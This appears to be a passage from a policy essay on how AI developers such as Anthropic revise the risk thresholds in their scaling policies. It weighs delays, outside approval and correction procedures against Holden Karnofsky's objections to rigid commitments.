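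Requiring a delay before a weaker threshold takes effect would go further. Under its 2023 policy, Anthropic promised to record changes before implementing them, but the current policy allows it to publish them on the day they take effect. With a six-month delay, a company couldn't exempt a model that was about to cross the threshold by weakening it. If abilities doubled every four months, they would grow 2.8-fold while the old threshold still applied. Stricter wording could take effect immediately. For revisions that are stricter in some ways and weaker in others, such as the one on biological weapons, the company could act on whichever version a model crossed first. However, if the old definition is wrong, a delay would make the company keep following it for months.

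Outside approval addresses the conflict of interest most directly. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has no veto. California's SB 53 requires companies to publish and justify important changes to their frameworks within 30 days, but not to get permission for them. An outside body with a veto might lack expertise or take too long, so it would be sensible to require its approval only for changes that weaken a threshold. Outside approval matters especially for Anthropic's research threshold, because crossing it is one of the conditions that make outside review of a risk report compulsory. Raising that threshold can therefore postpone the review that might have challenged the change.

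### Whether fixed definitions lock in mistakes

Karnofsky objects to rigid commitments mainly because people write them before they understand the problem. Companies may then spend scarce effort on the wrong safeguards, or follow the letter of a rule that no longer makes sense. For example, he notes that nine months after Anthropic applied ASL-3 protections, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high, despite a well-funded trial. He thinks it should be hard to change good policies for bad reasons, but that not every change should be hard.

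This is a strong argument against definitions that nobody can change, but a company can set both a definition and the procedure for correcting it in advance. Anthropic's 2023 policy did this for its tests. If a model set off a test before the next protections were ready, Anthropic had to pause training and investigate. If it confirmed that the test was too cautious and the model wasn't close to dangerous, it could build new tests, but it had to update the policy before it continued training. A company using this procedure could correct an overly cautious test within weeks, but would have to show that the model was safe before benefiting from the correction.

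Karnofsky also argues that companies assess risk more honestly when an unwelcome finding doesn't force them into a drastic response. Anthropic's declaration in November 2026 fits this view, since its policy no longer required a pause in most circumstances. But this is only one case, and Anthropic had just made the disclosures required to sell shares to the public. If he is right, a company faces a difficult choice between a threshold it will readily admit to crossing and one that commits it to substantial action.
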